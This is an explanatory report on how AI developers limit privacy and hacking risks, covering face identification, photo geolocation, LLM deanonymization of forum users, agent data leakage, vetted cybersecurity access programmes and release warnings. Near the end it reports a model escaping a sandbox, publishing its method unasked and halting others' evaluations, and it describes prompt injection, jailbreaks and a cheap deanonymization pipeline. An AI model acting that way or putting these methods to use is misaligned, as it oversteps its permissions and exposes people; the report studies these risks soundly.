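A model that had memorized no personal data could still expose people. It could identify a stranger in a photograph supplied by a user, or work out where the photograph was taken. It could also work out who writes under a pseudonym. An assistant that reads a user's email could tell a colleague something the user had told only a doctor. Extraction tests, which check for memorized data, miss these risks because the information comes from the user, the web or the user's files.

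### Microsoft's limits on face recognition

Microsoft sells face and voice analysis to other businesses through its cloud service, Azure. In June 2022, it removed some of these functions and restricted others.

| What Microsoft did | Functions |
|---|---|
| Retired | Estimating emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup |
| Limited to approved customers | Identifying a face, checking that a face belongs to a particular person, recognising celebrities, recognising speakers by voice |
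| Left open to all customers | Finding a face in a picture, and detecting things like blur, glasses or the angle of the head |

Microsoft immediately cut off new customers' access to the retired functions and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It explained that researchers don't agree on what an emotion is, and that expressions don't reliably match feelings across regions, groups of people and situations. It also worried that customers would use guesses about age or gender to stereotype people or deny them services.

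Emotion recognition was easy for Microsoft to retire because it didn't work reliably and so had few legitimate uses. Identification does work, and people use it for tasks such as unlocking doors, so Microsoft restricted who could have it instead of retiring it. Microsoft also kept the retired functions for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

The limits have since become tighter. Microsoft says that only customers who work directly with one of its account teams can now apply, and only for approved uses. It has banned US police departments from using the service since June 2020, and says the ban will last until the country has strong regulation grounded in human rights. Approved customers must also notify the people whose biometric data they process. The account-team rule is a rather odd way to protect privacy, because it favours large customers, who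 don't necessarily have better intentions than small ones.

### Face identification in GPT-4

OpenAI had a harder problem with GPT-4's image feature in 2023 because GPT-4 is a general model that uses the same abilities to describe a face and to recognise it. Microsoft, by contrast, could switch off a separate emotion function.

From March 2023, OpenAI let Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, build an assistant on the feature. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September it had 16,000 testers, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what people looked like, including their own relatives.

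During the pilot, OpenAI began blurring faces and leaving out descriptions of people. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called this frustrating for blind users, who wanted only what a sighted person learns by looking around. Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking for descriptions, not names. Blurring is a strong protection against identification because the model never receives a recognisable face, but it also prevents the model from describing that face.

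OpenAI therefore trained the model to refuse to identify people, and began designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes product describe faces. It tested the refusals on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who stood in for private people. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. OpenAI published these results on 25 September as it made the feature broadly available.

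The 0% measures what the model would tell a user, and a jailbreak might still get it to name someone. But the danger was limited. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 could recognise only people who appear in many online images and was far less capable than dedicated face search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes.

Refusal was probably the right choice here because a request to name the person in a photograph is easy to recognise, but refusing also blocks harmless requests. OpenAI asked whether a model should be able to identify a picture of the mathematician Alan Turing, and whether blind users should get special consideration, but left both questions open.

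### The rules on faces and voices now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building face recognition databases without people's consent or using biometric data to identify people in public spaces in real time. Customers also may not infer sensitive attributes from biometric data, or infer people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, and police and intelligence work needs its approval.

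Other developers rely on their models refusing to identify people. Anthropic stated in its 2025 documentation that Claude would refuse to name people in images, and Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* has the same rule for its Nova models. A voice can also identify a person, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* includes speaker identification among the risks OpenAI evaluated.

Public pressure can matter as much as these policies. In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's smart glasses. The feature appeared designed to identify people seen by the camera (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). It didn't seem to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology. More than 70 advocacy groups, including EPIC (2026), had already demanded that Meta scrap it because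 it would let stalkers silently identify strangers. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's story, though Meta can put it back. Glasses that name strangers would be much more dangerous than a chatbot that does so, because the wearer could identify people without visibly taking a photograph.

### Locating a photograph

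A model can use buildings, plants and road signs to infer where a photo or video was taken. A journalist could use this ability to check whether a video of an air strike really shows the town named in the caption, and a stalker could use it to locate a former partner from a picture they took from a new balcony.

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 could usually narrow a photograph's location to a city at best, which made it less likely that someone could find a person with the model alone. But *GeoShield* (2025) cites research in which OpenAI's later model o3 located photographs to street level in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests on privacy-sensitive images in which o3 was far more accurate than people without special training. Clues from a simulated attacker improved the models' guesses. This is a danger for anyone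 hiding from a former partner, because the former partner may have such clues, including which city they moved to or where their friends live.

Removing a model's ability to work out where a photo was taken would be very difficult without making it worse at many harmless tasks, because it needs the same knowledge to translate a street sign or describe a view to a blind user. The developer could instead give precise locations only to vetted users such as newsrooms. But most people with a good reason to ask, such as someone who has inherited family photographs, don't belong to an organisation that the developer could vet.

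Refusing every request would deny help to the same people. A model could instead choose how precise to be, which is the idea behind *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026). In its tests, the model must give the location in as much detail as seems appropriate from the picture. It might name the exact square for a photograph of a cathedral but only the country for a view from someone's bedroom. The tests also include requests for more detail, like those a determined user would make.

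This seems the best option available, although it depends on what is in the picture. The journalist's video may show a residential street, and the stalker may crop out the balcony. A developer that uses this approach should measure how often the model gives away a home address and how often it withholds a harmless location.

### Identifying the authors of pseudonymous accounts

Many people post under a made-up name and assume that nobody will bother to find out who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have made that assumption unsafe.

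The researchers needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in 86 cases, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

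In a larger experiment, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They measured recall, the share of accounts the method correctly found, and precision, the share of its matches that were right. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1% with the language models. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings from Netflix, had a recall of 0.1%.

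These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful whistleblower, because someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying very hard to hide. Recall was much lower, at 2.8% with 99% precision, when the researchers divided Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match them. The method worked much better on people who had written more. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

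The researchers also tested the agent on real anonymized material, a set of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and appeared to get nine right and two wrong. The researchers had to check these matches by hand, so the count is uncertain. Still, ordinary web searches were enough to undo some of the protection Anthropic had meant to give these people.

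Precision also depends on whether the person is among the candidates at all. Suppose an employer checks 10,000 anonymous accounts against its staff list, and only 100 of them belong to staff. If the method finds 45% of those 100 and wrongly names an employee for 0.5% of the other 9,900 accounts, it produces

100 × 0.45 = 45 correct names and 9,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50 wrong ones.

More than half of the accused employees would be innocent. The employer could demand stronger evidence before naming anyone, but would then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, in another Reddit test, the method could still find about 9% of the identifiable users, with 90% of its identifications correct, when only one account in 10,000 had a match.

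A skilled investigator could already do this work, and the models mostly use the same clues. The main change is the cost. An investigator who needs several hours per account will look into a few suspects, but at $4 per account, a government could use a model to check 10,000 critics for $40,000. The models add little risk for people who were already high-value targets, but a lot for everyone else.

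None of the restrictions used for faces works well against these attacks. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block them, because an attacker can split the work into summarizing, searching and ranking, which all look harmless. Removing those functions would leave the model able to do very little, and limiting them to vetted users would make no sense. Developers can still watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, and websites can make it harder to download users' posts in bulk. The researchers withheld their code because no good defence exists once posts are public.

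### Contextual integrity

A rule against disclosing personal data would make an assistant with access to someone's accounts useless, since it couldn't even book a flight without giving the airline a name. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a better rule, that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but wouldn't expect to reach a bank's loan officer.

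*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five things that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. For example, a user might tell an assistant about an epilepsy diagnosis, ask it to book a specialist, and later ask it to tell the office about a morning off.

| Part of the flow | Booking the specialist | Message to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The user | The user |
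| Sender | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The clinic | The user's manager |
| Type of information | Epilepsy diagnosis | Epilepsy diagnosis |
| Conditions on passing it on | Confidential, for treatment | None agreed |

The assistant discloses the same fact about the same person both times, but only the message to the office violates the user's privacy. A filter that blocked medical information would prevent both disclosures.

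Memory makes such mistakes more likely, because the user may have mentioned the diagnosis months earlier and forgotten about it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites evidence that people share health details freely with chatbots, and that they disclose more to a computer they believe isn't judging them. It also describes a survey of 300 ChatGPT users, who judged whether sharing was appropriate more by safeguards such as anonymization than by the recipient's trustworthiness. The results from Lermen and colleagues suggest that these users trusted anonymization too much.

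### How often assistants disclose too much

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, measured wrongful disclosure by agents that carried out tasks across email, documents, calendars and other applications. Average leakage rates varied greatly with the type of information:

| Information | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| US social security numbers | 29.4% |
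| Credit card information | 17.1% |

The agents apparently protect information that looks secret wherever it appears, but are much worse at judging whether ordinary information suits the recipient. A leaked hotel booking can do more harm than a leaked card number, because a bank can cancel the card, while the booking could tell a stalker where someone will sleep. Leak rates were highest for information taken from calendars and for information sent to WhatsApp. These rates come from test tasks and could be quite different in everyday use, but a 17.1% leak rate for credit cards is still hard to excuse.

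*Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39% of the time on an earlier benchmark. The tests differ too much to show whether assistants have become better or worse. *Loyal Agents* also reports that another team substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure by training a model on a small set of invented examples, without making it worse at its tasks.

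Contextual integrity is less helpful when the recipient is an opponent. If an assistant negotiates the price of a car, the seller may ask friendly questions to find out how much the buyer can afford. The buyer's budget isn't a forbidden topic in this setting, but revealing it could cost the buyer thousands. *Loyal Agents* trains models for situations where the other side is looking for information to use against the user.

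Limiting what an assistant can see makes more sense for preventing these leaks than limiting who may use it or training it to refuse requests. Restricting access would do little because the user is usually the victim, and refusal training doesn't fit well because the user's request is reasonable and the assistant has merely included too much in its answer. *Privacy Conductor* enforces limits on what the assistant can see from outside the model, and *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary that keeps an assistant's memories from reaching the wrong audience. An assistant that arranges meetings, for example, could see when its user is busy but not why. It then couldn't reveal the epilepsy appointment, but it might offer to move the appointment for a sales call because it wouldn't know what the appointment was for.

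## Restricted access and how it is widened

Vetting users can help prevent hacking, though it does little to protect their privacy. A bank's security team and someone who wants to rob the bank can make the same request to turn a software flaw into a working attack. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran programmes that checked who was asking and gave approved users access to capabilities that the public didn't get.

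### Restricting a model or one of its functions

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it gave only people in the programme access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. The restriction covered every use of the model, not just hacking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the caution was warranted, partly because maintainers of Linux and curl had said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from junk to real findings.

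Since June, Anthropic has mostly restricted functions instead. Its current models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, differ only in their safeguards, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did, and only vetted users can use Mythos. The public seems to lose little outside cybersecurity and biology. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

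Restricting a function is clearly better for the public, provided the safeguards hold. In April, nobody could reach Mythos Preview by jailbreaking an older model, but someone who jailbreaks Fable may reach some of Mythos's abilities. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release. It launched Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's wide safety margin made its safeguards much less precise, which may explain the quick change.

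A company can also give people the model's results without letting them instruct the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with security firms and consultancies, which use the restricted models on their customers' behalf. The customers never get direct access. Withholding direct access removes most of the opportunity for jailbreaks. But a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too, so the company has to make sure customers scan only their own code.

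### The main programmes

The table compares the programmes' conditions, taken mostly from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), OpenAI's rules for Daybreak and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| Programme | Who can get in | Who selects | What users must accept | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations whose software or services many others rely on | Anthropic, working with the US government | Anthropic's security requirements; security work only | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 |
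| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations; individuals at the lowest tier only | Anthropic, with the US government at the top tier | Identity checks, secure logins and, by default, storage of their data for monitoring | Fewer blocks on defensive work; at higher tiers, also on authorised attacks and tests of critical systems |
| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Organisations; individuals at the Blue tier only | OpenAI | Identity checks, monitoring, authorised internal work only | Blue: fewer refusals from some general models. Red: fewer from newer ones too, plus specialised hacking models |
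| Fairwind (Google) | Organisations, with priority for defenders such as governments, health care and telecoms | Google | Background checks, individual logins, tracking of staff use, no sharing or resale | Early access to advanced models; for some partners, a special cybersecurity model |

Anthropic also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which biology researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. As in cybersecurity, the reason is that a classifier blocking help with dangerous viruses will also block some people who study them.

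The conditions get stricter as the abilities get more dangerous. At Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, an independent researcher needs a paid account, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. They must carry out background checks, and at most 75 people may use the model. The top tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids and allows 25 users. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and interference in elections.

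Anthropic may refuse access even to an honest organisation. In an October version of the rules, it said it considers whether anyone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The extra caution makes sense because vetting a firm reveals little about what its customers will do with the results.

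### How access widened

Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more, in more than 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it opened the three tiers to applications. By December, individuals who earn rewards for reporting software flaws could apply to use Mythos 5.2, eight months after Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations.

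OpenAI widened access partly because defenders complained that models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) supports the complaint with figures on how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or linking several flaws into one attack.

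| Model and access in August 2026 | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to these requests because it removed only the safeguards around Sol, and Sol itself was still trained to refuse. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. Blue is more useful for routine defence, such as checking code or investigating a break-in.

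On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, and rated it Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow. At the end of November, Red customers still needed separate approval for it. The Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

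Google published no selection criteria when it limited its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In October, Google extended Fairwind to hundreds more partners.

In a staged release, the developer is supposed to gather evidence between steps. Anthropic published results from Glasswing before expanding it, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and found it below the Critical level before offering it. But neither Anthropic's June and August announcements nor OpenAI's August announcement included a preset test result that would trigger the next step. Demand from defenders and the expectation that rivals would soon catch up seem to have mattered at least as much as the test results.

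### Gemini 4 Argon's 13 days

Google widened access to its flagship model much faster. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), a post published on 30 September, announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for now. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that trusted cyber defenders would get it first, followed by paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. Google gave no date for a general launch.

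Kavukcuoglu announced Argon's general launch on 13 October, saying it was available to everyone, though in practice users had to pay. Developers and businesses could connect their software to the model, and subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans could use it in the Gemini app and Google Search, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the launch to Google's wish to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

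Thirteen days is very little time for repairs. Anthropic found that serious flaws discovered by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a defender who found one on the first day would typically still have been waiting for the patch when Argon went on general sale. The delay could still have been useful for watching how a small group used the model. Google published its account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on the day of the general launch, so outsiders could not examine it beforehand.

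### The case for letting defenders in first

The argument for giving defenders a head start has four steps:

1. Defenders use the model to find flaws that nobody knew about.
2. The people who maintain the software repair them.
3. The people who run the software install the repairs.
4. All of this happens before attackers get equally good tools.

The argument depends on every step, because a flaw that someone has found remains open to attack until it is repaired and the repair is installed.

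Glasswing has produced the most public evidence on the first step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

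In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. But the argument depends less on which model found the flaws than on defenders having found them.

### The gap between finding and fixing

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws. The table shows what happened to those the model rated high or critical.

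| By 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Experts found to be real | 1,587 |
| Experts agreed were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

About 91% of the reported flaws that experts checked were real. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three explanations. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had barely begun. The count was probably too low, because some repairs are not announced. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

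Schneier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could have used them. It could still publish a list of flaws without those details, and it began doing so on 22 May.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked that list in early September. He counted 26,153 findings in total, of which 2,736 had reached the list and 202 were marked as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. The higher figure is 1.6% of the total, which exaggerates the failure because most of the findings were unchecked and many were minor.

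More worryingly, only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer after five months. People have to check each one first, and a stronger model doesn't help them check faster. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Maintainers also gave lower severity ratings than Claude did. Where the list gave both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

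Companies that repair their own code do much better than open-source projects. Business customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers could fix the code themselves, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. So the second step of the argument works fairly well for large companies but badly for the volunteer projects they also rely on.

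There is much less evidence on the third step. Anthropic's May figures count patches, not the computers that have installed them, and the company acknowledged that installation often comes long after a patch is released. Publishing a patch can help attackers for a while, because they can study the change to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may have been the first comparable model at finding flaws, and Z.ai released its weights less than five months after Glasswing began. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, so defenders probably kept their lead in that skill for longer.

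A temporary restriction on access is worthwhile if defenders finish important repairs before rivals catch up. Critics can fairly object that rivals will catch up whatever one company does, but this is already a premise of the defenders' argument. The objection is stronger against a restriction that continues after attackers have found another source.

Defenders also cannot find and fix every flaw in one round. After Mozilla's large repair effort in the spring, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards. Defenders may therefore need a new head start with each stronger model, and the time is most valuable to organisations that can repair their software as quickly as Mozilla.

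### A model of who is delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the trade-off into a mathematical model. A developer has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and it can keep access controlled, let selected defenders in before publishing the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Three groups respond:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as a state agency, can steal a model, copy one through its answers or use a foreign one.
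- **Opportunistic attackers** have few such routes and mostly use what is easy to get.
- **Defenders** are spread across many organisations, and many of them have few alternatives too.

The main result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. In Commey's basic example, they take a little over a year on average and defenders take about 1.4 years. After one year of restriction, the probability that each group still lacks a substitute is

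e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 for defenders.

If the model is equally useful to defenders and foreign spies, releasing it at that point would on average add more to the defenders' abilities than to the spies'. But it would also give opportunistic attackers nearly its full benefit, since hardly any of them would have found a substitute. Restriction can therefore be right even when it delays defenders more than foreign spies.

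Commey also calculates the chance that selected defenders put their protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let 1/μ be the average time that defenders need, 1/λ the average time that attackers need, and τ the length of the head start, all in years. The chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the basic example, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average. A one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time, and a 13-day head start like Argon's succeeds 8% of the time. Argon stayed on Google's servers, so its release gave attackers less than published weights would have. If defenders need two years on average, a one-year head start succeeds only 26% of the time, and an endless one 34%. In the Glasswing results, volunteers could repair flaws only slowly, so paying for more people to do repairs may achieve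 more than extending the restriction.

Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions to see when delay helps overall. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them, mostly when opportunistic misuse was severe and attackers found substitutes slowly. Giving defenders a head start was best in 31.3%, and publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6%. Immediate release did better when many independent defenders could make good use of the model.

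These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With narrower or wider ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% to 32.3% of cases. The model also has no option for a hosted service that anyone can use with its hacking functions blocked, which is what Anthropic chose with Fable 5. The model is better for showing what a developer should measure than for choosing a policy. Before restricting an AI system, a developer should estimate how soon each group could get something similar elsewhere, and how quickly the chosen defenders can install repairs.

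### Who gains from early access

Selective access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's list of Glasswing launch partners included CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. Early access gave them a head start over both competitors and attackers.

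Anthropic could argue that these firms protect a very large number of customers and that it had to start with a group small enough to supervise. That was a good reason in April, when speed mattered, but it gets weaker the longer a company hand-picks the firms that get access. Open applications with published requirements are fairer, and OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion. An independent appeal would help, particularly for a small firm whose larger competitor is also the AI company's partner.

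Small maintainers may be left out because they lack the time or money to take part. The companies have responded with subsidies. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in August, and TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits. Eligible groups include local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also describes a pilot that trains people who defend local governments and water systems. The training may well be more useful than the credits, because volunteers who have asked for fewer bug reports don't need free access to a model that writes more of them, unless it also does much of the checking and repair.

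Poorer countries have a stronger complaint about restricted access. Most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June provide infrastructure to many countries, so a repair to widely used software can protect people far from the company that made it. But users have to install the repair, and a hospital with old computers and no security staff may never do so. Local software doesn't benefit unless someone in the country has access. OpenAI's training pilot is for US defenders, and Anthropic's top tier requires a review with the US government. The companies could let regional security centres scan software for organisations that would never qualify on their own, much as their commercial partners already do for paying customers.

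### Whether good safeguards make staging unnecessary

A developer that can measure dangerous abilities accurately, resist jailbreaks and detect misuse has less reason to release a model in stages, because it already knows what it is releasing and can stop people from abusing it. Staging adds especially little when a new model is only slightly better than one the public already has.

Developers are not yet very good at testing or safeguards, as Fable 5's suspension three days after launch showed. If a developer first releases a model to a few hundred users, it can watch them closely and correct a mistake before it reaches millions. That is a reason for a short, monitored first stage, but not for keeping a model restricted for months without learning anything new.

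Better safeguards also make special access for defenders more necessary, because they stop honest testers as well as criminals.

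## Safety warnings as a condition of release

A developer can release a system to everyone and tell them what to watch out for. A safety warning is information meant to change how people act without changing their access. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes is a warning, because people who ignore it get the same answers as people who read it. The identity checks for OpenAI's Daybreak programme are a restriction, since anyone who fails them doesn't get in.

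Warnings take little effort to add, and they avoid false positives because they don't block honest users. But the developer then depends on people it doesn't control to prevent harm.

### Who gets the warning

| Audience | Usual form | What the developer of Heron, the invented model, might write |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and programmers who build on the system | Documentation, instructions for use | Heron sometimes deletes files it should keep, so run it on a copy |
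| Users, at the moment of use | A label, a pop-up or a sentence in the answer | Heron is about to delete this folder; check it first |
| The public | An announcement or report | Models can now break into networks like these without help |

Documentation, including system cards, can be long and exact because some people read it as part of their job, but a user in the middle of a task will probably read one sentence at most.

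A public warning reaches people who may never use the system but could be harmed by it. OpenAI gave one on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Other companies had almost four weeks to prepare before the release, although they couldn't learn from a general announcement which of their programs to repair.

### When a warning can replace a restriction

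A warning can replace a restriction if the person who gets it is the person at risk, understands it and can act on it. The warning about deleted files meets all three conditions. The programmer would lose the files, knows what a copy is and can make one in a minute. Limiting Heron to vetted firms would prevent few extra losses and keep everyone else from using it.

Deliberate misuse does not meet the first condition. A criminal who reads that Heron can break into networks is in no danger from it and may welcome the information, while the victim never sees the warning.

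Warnings also don't protect people whose data a system exposes. Heron's developer could tell users that answers may contain personal information, but this relies on users to protect a stranger's privacy, which a stalker won't do. The developer could also warn the customer whose phone number Heron memorized, but the customer can't remove the number from the model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic fake sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, but not warnings to users.

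Third parties can sometimes act on a warning if the developer knows who they are. When Astra found two unreported flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software during testing, OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers, who could repair them.

The first condition needs some flexibility, because many warnings go to organisations rather than to the people at risk. When a hospital buys a diagnostic system, for example, the warning goes to the hospital, but the patient is the one who could be harmed. The warning can still work if professional duties or the threat of a lawsuit make the hospital answerable for what happens to the patient.

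### The warning about Mythos Preview's recklessness

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because users could misuse its hacking ability. It also warned those partners about actions the model might take on its own.

Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation running on a server, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations too, despite specific warnings to be careful.

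Anthropic saw nothing as severe from the final version but didn't think the tendency had completely gone, so it advised partners about where not to use the model. It also said that an automatic check in its coding tool would substantially reduce the risk but probably not eliminate it.

This was a reasonable use of a warning because the partners were mostly risking their own systems, had the expertise to understand the problem, and could choose where to run the model.

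However, Anthropic's tests had not revealed how serious the problem was when the company first gave the model to staff. Its automated behavioural tests could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. A developer can't warn people about a fault it hasn't found, so choosing a warning over a restriction doesn't reduce the need for good tests.

### OpenAI's warnings about Astra and connected features

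Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI told users that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking. If the monitor for unauthorised actions paused a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user might have to review the action before the model continued. In software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

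This warning also meets the conditions, since users risk losing their own time and can avoid leaving an urgent job unattended. But it covers only a side effect of the safeguards, and OpenAI did not rely on a warning to deal with the hacking risk itself.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes warnings for some features that connect ChatGPT, the Atlas browser or Codex to the web and other services. These connections create a risk of prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions, for example on a web page, to trick the model into doing something harmful such as revealing the user's private data. A programmer who gives Codex internet access now sees an "Elevated Risk" label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate. OpenAI argues that users should be able to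 decide whether to accept the risk.

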